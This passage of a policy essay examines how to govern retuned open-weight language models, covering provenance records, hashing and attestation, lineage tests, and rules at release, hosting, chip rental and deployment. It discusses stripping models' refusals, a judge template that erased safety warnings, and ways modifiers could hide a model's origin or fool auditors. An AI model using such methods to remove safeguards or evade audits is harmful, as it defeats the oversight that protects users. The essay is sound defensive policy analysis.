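The order of the answers matters less in SAO than it could in some other pipelines. Model judges tend to favour the answer they see first, but both of SAO's answers came from the same model with the same settings, so this bias would make the labels more random without slanting them towards any particular view. If one model always wrote the first answer and another wrote the second, the order could affect what the trained model learned.

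Lineage is the hardest field to complete for someone modifying an existing model. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, the nine-billion-parameter version learned from a larger model's predictions, so it was trained partly on model-made data. Yin and colleagues couldn't have traced the larger model's training, but they could have linked to Google's report. Lineage is worth recording partly because hidden traits pass more easily between models that share a starting model.

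Even a complete record wouldn't establish that the trained model is safe, so a deployer should give the most weight to the fields on testing. For SAO, those fields would show that no one has reported testing its refusals.

Most of this record would be little work for a hobbyist, since a script can fill in most of the eighteen fields during the run and the 60,000 pairs would take up less than half a gigabyte. The tests take more effort. A sensible minimum for small modifiers would be the exact starting model, the templates, the judge, the dataset hash and a list of tests, with "not tested" as an acceptable answer. Companies that sell a modified model or offer it to large numbers of people could reasonably be required to complete the rest.

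### Checking whether a record is true

A modifier can fill in every field of the record and still lie about the data. Several methods make such lying harder, but each checks only part of the record.

The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same one. If the firm publishes the hash of its data with the model, a court can later check within seconds whether the file it receives is the same. The hash can't show whether the firm trained on that file or hashed a cleaned-up version of the real data. Saving the same pairs in another format also changes the hash, so the record has to specify the format.

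The firm can also prove that particular pairs belong to the dataset without handing over the whole file. It hashes each pair separately, joins the hashes two at a time and hashes the results, then repeats this until one hash is left:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\Vert\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two hashes end to end. The firm publishes only the last hash. To prove that a pair was in the dataset, it reveals the pair and one neighbouring hash at each level. With $n$ pairs there are $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels, which is 16 for 60,000 pairs, so the hashes in each proof take only 512 bytes. An auditor can then choose 300 pairs at random, knowing that the firm can't replace any that would embarrass it.

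A company that regards its criteria as a trade secret can publish a hash of the judge's template and show the text only to a regulator or a court. It should first add a long random string to the template, because otherwise a competitor could guess likely wordings until one produced the same hash. A customer such as the shop chain would still not know what the company had told the judge.

The case for secrecy also seems weaker for criteria than for datasets. xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public, and it may have spent a great deal on them. SAO's four criteria, however, are ordinary ideas about good answers. A company with a more sophisticated template could publish what it told the judge to prefer and withhold the wording that makes the judge reliable.

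#### Signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. Signing a record takes almost no effort, but the signer may still have lied, and an anonymous modifier can create a new key in seconds. Signatures are more useful when the key belongs to a known company, because the company can't easily deny having made a false statement. An outside auditor could also sign a statement that it had seen the templates and data.

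Some chips support remote attestation, which means they can sign a description of the program they are running. If that program generates the data, trains the model and hashes both, the signature links the data to the model without anyone needing to trust the modifier. Nvidia introduced this feature with its H100 chips, the generation after the A100s that Yin and colleagues used.

This method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access, which a modifier who owns the machine has. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the modifier rents the chips from a reputable cloud company.

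#### Repeating the work

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier repeats some stretches of the training, from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results nearly match the saved copies. A second test helps reveal whether a given example was used, because a model briefly fits examples it was just trained on better than it fits others.

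The results will rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The verifier has to accept small differences, so a small amount of hidden data might go unnoticed. The verifier also sees the data and weights, which many companies wouldn't want.

Repeating even short stretches of a large training run can be expensive, but a verifier could repeat SAO's entire training stage for about three dollars at the prices estimated earlier, or perhaps thirty with less efficient use of the chip. Proof of training data may therefore be most practical for the small runs that regulation tends to leave out, although researchers have mostly discussed it as a way to monitor powerful models.

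A verifier can check the judging separately. Suppose the Belgian firm publishes its 60,000 pairs but leaves the line about hedging out of its record. The verifier runs the published template twice on 2,000 of the pairs and gets the same verdict both times on 1,940 of them (97%). If the hidden line had changed 3,000 of the firm's 60,000 verdicts, the published template would match the firm's verdicts on only about 1,850 of the 2,000 pairs (92%), too few to be explained by chance. The test would cost a few cents, and reading the pairs on which the verdicts differed might reveal what the firm had left out.

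Checking the templates, verdicts and training wouldn't catch every trick. A firm could use an unbiased template to generate ten datasets, then publish and train on only the one whose slant it preferred, and every check would pass. The record should therefore include discarded runs, but a verifier has no reliable way to discover runs that the firm doesn't report.

#### Tests of lineage

If whoever modified a model names the wrong starting model or none, other people can often identify it from the weights. SAO made about 470 updates with a learning rate of at most one millionth. With the usual training methods, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so few weights would have moved by more than about 0.0005. The trained model's weights are therefore nearly identical to Gemma's, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from scratch don't resemble each other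 this way. Comparing the files takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison with the original model. More careful tests match up the units first, but extensive further training still weakens the resemblance. Any such test also requires a list of possible ancestors to compare the model with.

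When the weights aren't available, a tester can compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same next word and compared this with the rate for unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, they found 80% to 90% of those derived from another model, and 90% to 95% of their identifications were correct. Most of the models were small, and the largest had four billion parameters. A deployer could use this method on a service that runs on somebody else's computers, but with 5% to 10% of identifications wrong, the test alone isn't reliable enough to justify a penalty.

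These tests check whether two models share an ancestor. They are much less suited to identifying which model wrote another's training data, since the two needn't share any weights. An investigator who obtained the dataset could try to recognise the author from its style, but Armstrong found that this can fail badly when someone has rewritten the text. He let one classifier give no answer when its confidence was low. After passages were rewritten in a different style, it still named a single wrong source for 41% of them on average, and for 86% of those from the worst-affected model.

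Lineage tests offer some protection against people who file no record or a false one, but they can't make anyone file an accurate one. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result anonymously is unlikely to attach the template they used. The records are mainly for the many modifiers who mean no harm and the deployers who depend on them. If most reputable modifiers published records, a deployer could treat a missing record as a reason to test a model more thoroughly or choose another.

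## Where rules could apply: release, hosting and use

A modifier can finish a self-synthetic training run on one rented chip within a day without anyone else knowing. Rules could instead apply at other points: when the original developer releases the weights, when a host distributes a modified version, when someone rents chips, and when a deployer offers the modified model to customers.

The Belgian software firm is a good test case because it meant no harm and spent only about five dollars. A good rule would have covered its retuned Gemma without overburdening people who use open weights well, and somebody would need the power to enforce it.

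### Testing before release

Casper and colleagues discuss two precautions that original developers can take before publishing a model's weights. One is staged release, in which the developer first offers the model to selected users or through its own interface, and publishes the weights later if it finds nothing alarming. The other is to alter the model as an attacker might and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

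Developers could add self-synthetic runs to those tests for $5 to $50 each. Google could have retuned Gemma a hundred times with different judge's templates for $500 to $5,000, then checked which templates weakened its safeguards. But a tester would have had to think to tell the judge to avoid hedging, and then to ask about pool chlorine. Such tests can show how easily a model's safeguards erode, but they can't cover every preference a modifier might train in.

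Tests before release would do little more to users than delay their access, but it's less clear that anyone would make developers run them. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after release, but many people use a model more or less as they found it and benefit from any safeguards still in place.

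The leading American labs want an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them legally when they cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose requiring labs that claim this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

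The government could then withhold a benefit from a lab that skipped the evaluations. But the bargain wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and the safe harbour covers antitrust law, not harm done by modified models. The bargain would give companies like the Belgian firm newer and better-tested models to start from, and leave them as free as before to change those models' values.

### Limiting who can download a model

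Toh and Jain would restrict access to a model according to how much damage it could do. Their first tier is for learning, and anyone could download its deliberately limited models anonymously. The second tier is for research and development. Its models are more capable, and users might have to register and prove their identity. The third tier covers models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use, through controlled access that records what they do.

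A model gets four ratings from 1 to 3, and the highest decides its tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

Here $T_C$ rates capability, $T_A$ autonomy and $T_D$ the stakes of the field where people will use the model. $T_S$ combines the model's declared purpose and demonstrated safety. A model with modest capability could therefore be placed in the third tier because it can act for long periods with authority over outside systems.

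GLM-5.3 would presumably be in the third tier, so a developer following the scheme would not have published its weights. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, would be in the first tier or the lower part of the second, and the Belgian firm could still have downloaded it. The scheme limits how capable a stranger's modified model can be, but it does little about the values people give to weaker models, which can still cause harm serious enough to put someone in hospital.

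The safety rating also has a problem. Toh and Jain would give a model the narrowest access within its tier, or provisionally move it up a tier, if people have shown that its safeguards can be removed. Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of all 21 models in their main comparison, so applying the rule strictly would restrict many of the small models that the first tier is supposed to keep open.

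Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define and govern the tiers. Internationally, they suggest a standards organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. That comparison seems optimistic, because companies follow internet standards so that their equipment works with everyone else's, whereas a developer who wants more downloads gains nothing by accepting a higher tier. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restrictions concentrate capability among fewer actors.

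Gomes objects that restricting access to model weights doesn't solve the fine-tuning problem, since Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on a closed model. But Toh and Jain point out that the owner of a closed model can notice such an attack and end the customer's access.

Gomes also argues that people shut out of monitored channels will move to unmonitored ones. The evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both suggest that people get around restrictions, but neither concerns model weights.

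The better argument against relying on access limits is that many capable models are already public and, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), cannot be recalled. A new restriction would affect only future models, and the five-dollar training run works on Gemma, which is already public.

The burden would fall heavily on countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who counted only 30 countries hosting public cloud regions with the kind of chips AI needs. For many of the others, downloading and adapting someone else's weights is the main way to have a model under local control.

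### What export controls can reach

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

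The episode shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model very quickly, if clumsily, but it cannot stop the use of published weights this way. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models and excluded published weights.

A writer for Just Security argues that extending controls to open models would require developers to verify who their customers are, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse at home. In the pool case, the controls would also, oddly, treat firms differently depending on their country. A firm in Belgium might need permission to download Gemma, while a firm in Ohio could add the same sentence about hedging to the same template without it.

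An American licensing scheme might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime either way.

Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues for openness on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, but it concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

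The companies have commercial reasons to say this, but others would lose too. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that restrictions would fall mainly on startups and other businesses that run open models themselves. These businesses rely on being able to keep using one version and inspect how it behaves. The Business Software Alliance says companies across industry sectors also benefit from the lower cost of open models, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

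### What a host can see

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) advises policymakers to abandon export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models. For modified models, the most obvious is Hugging Face, where the Belgian firm uploaded its file.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The ban may not cover a model that has only had its safeguards removed, since its maker may not have designed it for any of those purposes. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.3% of the two million public models the site already had in 2025. The count leaves out models whose safeguards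 someone removed without adding such a tag.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that was labeled in its name as a model for offensive cyber operations. Another version from the same publisher, also with its safeguards removed, was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and kept others. If it removed the model because of its name, publishers can avoid future removals by choosing names that don't reveal a model's purpose.

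People who publish such models, or the tools for making them, deny that removing refusals makes a model malicious. The developer of one tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and called the original safety training censorship. This view has some merit. Security researchers may need a model that will discuss an attack, and small models often refuse harmless requests. Perplexity also presented its changes to DeepSeek-R1 as removing censorship, and a host that banned every model with weakened refusals would have to decide whether to ban that one.

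Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes the main counterargument. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, he argues, but offering the result to everybody is different. The cost figures for GLM-5.3 support him up to a point, because a criminal who can download the result for free doesn't have to pay for computing or find an experienced team. Even Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind the technique, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

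None of this would have affected the Belgian firm, whose model had an innocent name and purpose. Besides checking names, a host could refuse uploads that lack a short provenance record that includes the judge's template. Providing this record would take honest modifiers a few minutes.

A host could also test uploads itself. Putting 500 harmful requests to a nine-billion-parameter model, at 800 tokens each, takes about

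$$2 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times 500 \times 800 = 7.2 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. That is less than half a cent of computing at the prices used for the SAO run, or about four cents at a tenth of the efficiency. Having another model mark the answers might double the bill, and larger models would cost more. Even so, a company of Hugging Face's size could probably afford to run a short refusal test on every new language model and show the result on its page. Such a test would reveal missing refusals. It wouldn't reveal missing warnings about chlorine unless someone had included that kind of question.

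Someone who modifies a model and dislikes a hosting site's rules can upload the file somewhere else. Most users look for models on the big sites, so uploading elsewhere makes it harder to reach an audience, but this is no obstacle to a criminal group sharing a file among its own members.

Hugging Face's incentives may soon change, because Nvidia has announced that it will buy the company. Nvidia sells chips used to train and run open models, so it benefits when Hugging Face hosts many models and attracts many users. It also has more money for testing than Hugging Face does, and governments could find it easier to pressure one large American company than many anonymous uploaders.

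### Renting chips and buying fine-tuning

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, much as banks have to check who opens an account. These "know your customer" checks would reveal who the customer is but not what they plan to use the chips for. The Belgian firm would have passed any identity check, and nothing about its order would have looked unusual.

Regulators could also require reports on large training runs. Toh and Jain note that a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten million times the firm's 10¹⁹. A threshold low enough to cover the firm would also cover any job that uses one modern chip for a little over two hours, so a data centre with a thousand such chips could generate about 11,000 reports a day.

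A threshold in between, such as 10²² operations, would be close to the amount Anthropic used to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. But it would miss an experienced team, which Anthropic estimates would need only about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. The team could also avoid detection by splitting the job between two cloud companies, unless the companies shared information.

Gomes proposes that chips sign a record of each training run above some threshold. The record would identify the hardware and list measured quantities such as the amount of computing. This would be harder to evade than a paper form and would let people share weights freely while governments kept some view of how people train them. But the record wouldn't include the judge's template, so a run that taught Gemma to give more warnings would look the same in it as the firm's run.

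In practice, old chips without the feature will also stay in use for years, and some computers never connect to a network. Gomes suggests operating licences that chips can check offline and that expire unless someone renews them. That may be reasonable for a data centre full of frontier chips, but it would be a heavy burden on a hobbyist who compresses a small model and trains an adapter on a gaming card at home.

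Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service are better placed to apply rules than companies that only rent out chips, because they can look at what the customer is doing. At present they mostly screen uploaded examples. In a self-synthetic run the customer might upload only two templates, so the service would have to screen those. Reading 200 words is much easier than reading 60,000 pairs, and a reviewer would spot an instruction to prefer answers that help with crimes, but would probably let through "Prefer answers that don't hedge." A customer who expected the service to object could also run the same pipeline on a rented chip.

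### Disclosing the models behind a product

A deployer is the easiest party to regulate because it is identifiable and has an address and customers. American proposals on the use of open models have so far focused on where the models come from.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. The two chairmen complain that people can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into products that inherit its behaviour but don't reveal where it came from.

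Their clearest example is Composer 2, a model that Anysphere sells in its coding tool, Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere built it on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the original. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending records can't show how widely companies use such models.

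The chairmen also warn that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for "a few thousand dollars in compute". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the committees' figure as $4,400, the same as Anthropic's. The two figures look like one estimate repeated, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

The report's recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bill of materials would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The chairmen would also keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

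In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Officials have discussed a milder measure for private companies, which would require those using Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to a November 18 Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb responded that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

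These measures classify models by country of origin, which is a poor guide to how their values were trained. The Belgian firm's model is derived from Gemma, so the pool-supply chain could truthfully report that it uses an American model. Thomson Reuters would have to report that it uses a Chinese one, although it spent months retraining Qwen to follow a human-rights constitution. Microsoft's version of R1 would carry the same label as the original, even though Microsoft largely removed the political evasions from its version.

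A model's origin is still useful information for a buyer. The chairmen argue that a company adopting a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and the original R1's evasions support their argument. Hidden traits can also pass between related models. But the same argument applies equally to whoever last modified the model, and a list of countries doesn't cover that person's choices.

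A bill of materials could cover both if, for each model in a product, the deployer also named the starting model and attached whatever the modifier disclosed about the judge and its criteria. The shop chain would have to ask the firm for a few lines of text. If the firm refused, the chain could record the refusal for its customers or insurers to consider.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that comes closer to addressing method. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A self-synthetic pipeline is one such use. Whether the requirement would cover a four-person firm retuning a two-year-old model would depend on how it defines a developer. The EU's one-third threshold shows how easily a definition can exclude such firms.

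Even without a new law, a public body buying a chatbot, such as a school system or tax office, can write the disclosure into its contract and refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't comply. Private buyers can do the same, though small ones like the shop chain have less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

Requiring deployers to disclose changes wouldn't cover someone who runs a modified model privately, including a criminal who has removed its refusals. The original developer's choice of what to publish is still the most effective control on that danger. Rules for hosts and deployers are better suited to models whose values someone has changed, carelessly or on purpose, before offering them to the public.

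| Where the rule applies | Would it reach the firm's run on Gemma? | Cost to legitimate users | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Indirectly, by showing how easily the safeguards erode | A delay | Governments, over developers in their own countries |
| Tiered access and export controls | No, because Gemma is small and already public | High for people who need strong open models | Governments, but not over leaked or foreign weights |
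| Hosting | Yes, if the host asks for the template | Low for a short form, higher if the host bans whole categories | The host, until the modifier moves to another site |
| Chip rental | Only if reports cover almost every job | Paperwork and less privacy | Cloud companies, but not on private machines |
| Fine-tuning services | Yes, if the firm uses one, but the reviewer might see no problem | Low | The company selling the service |
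| Use in a product | Yes, if deployers must disclose the judge's criteria; no, if they disclose only the country of origin | Modest, and mostly on deployers | Regulators and large buyers |
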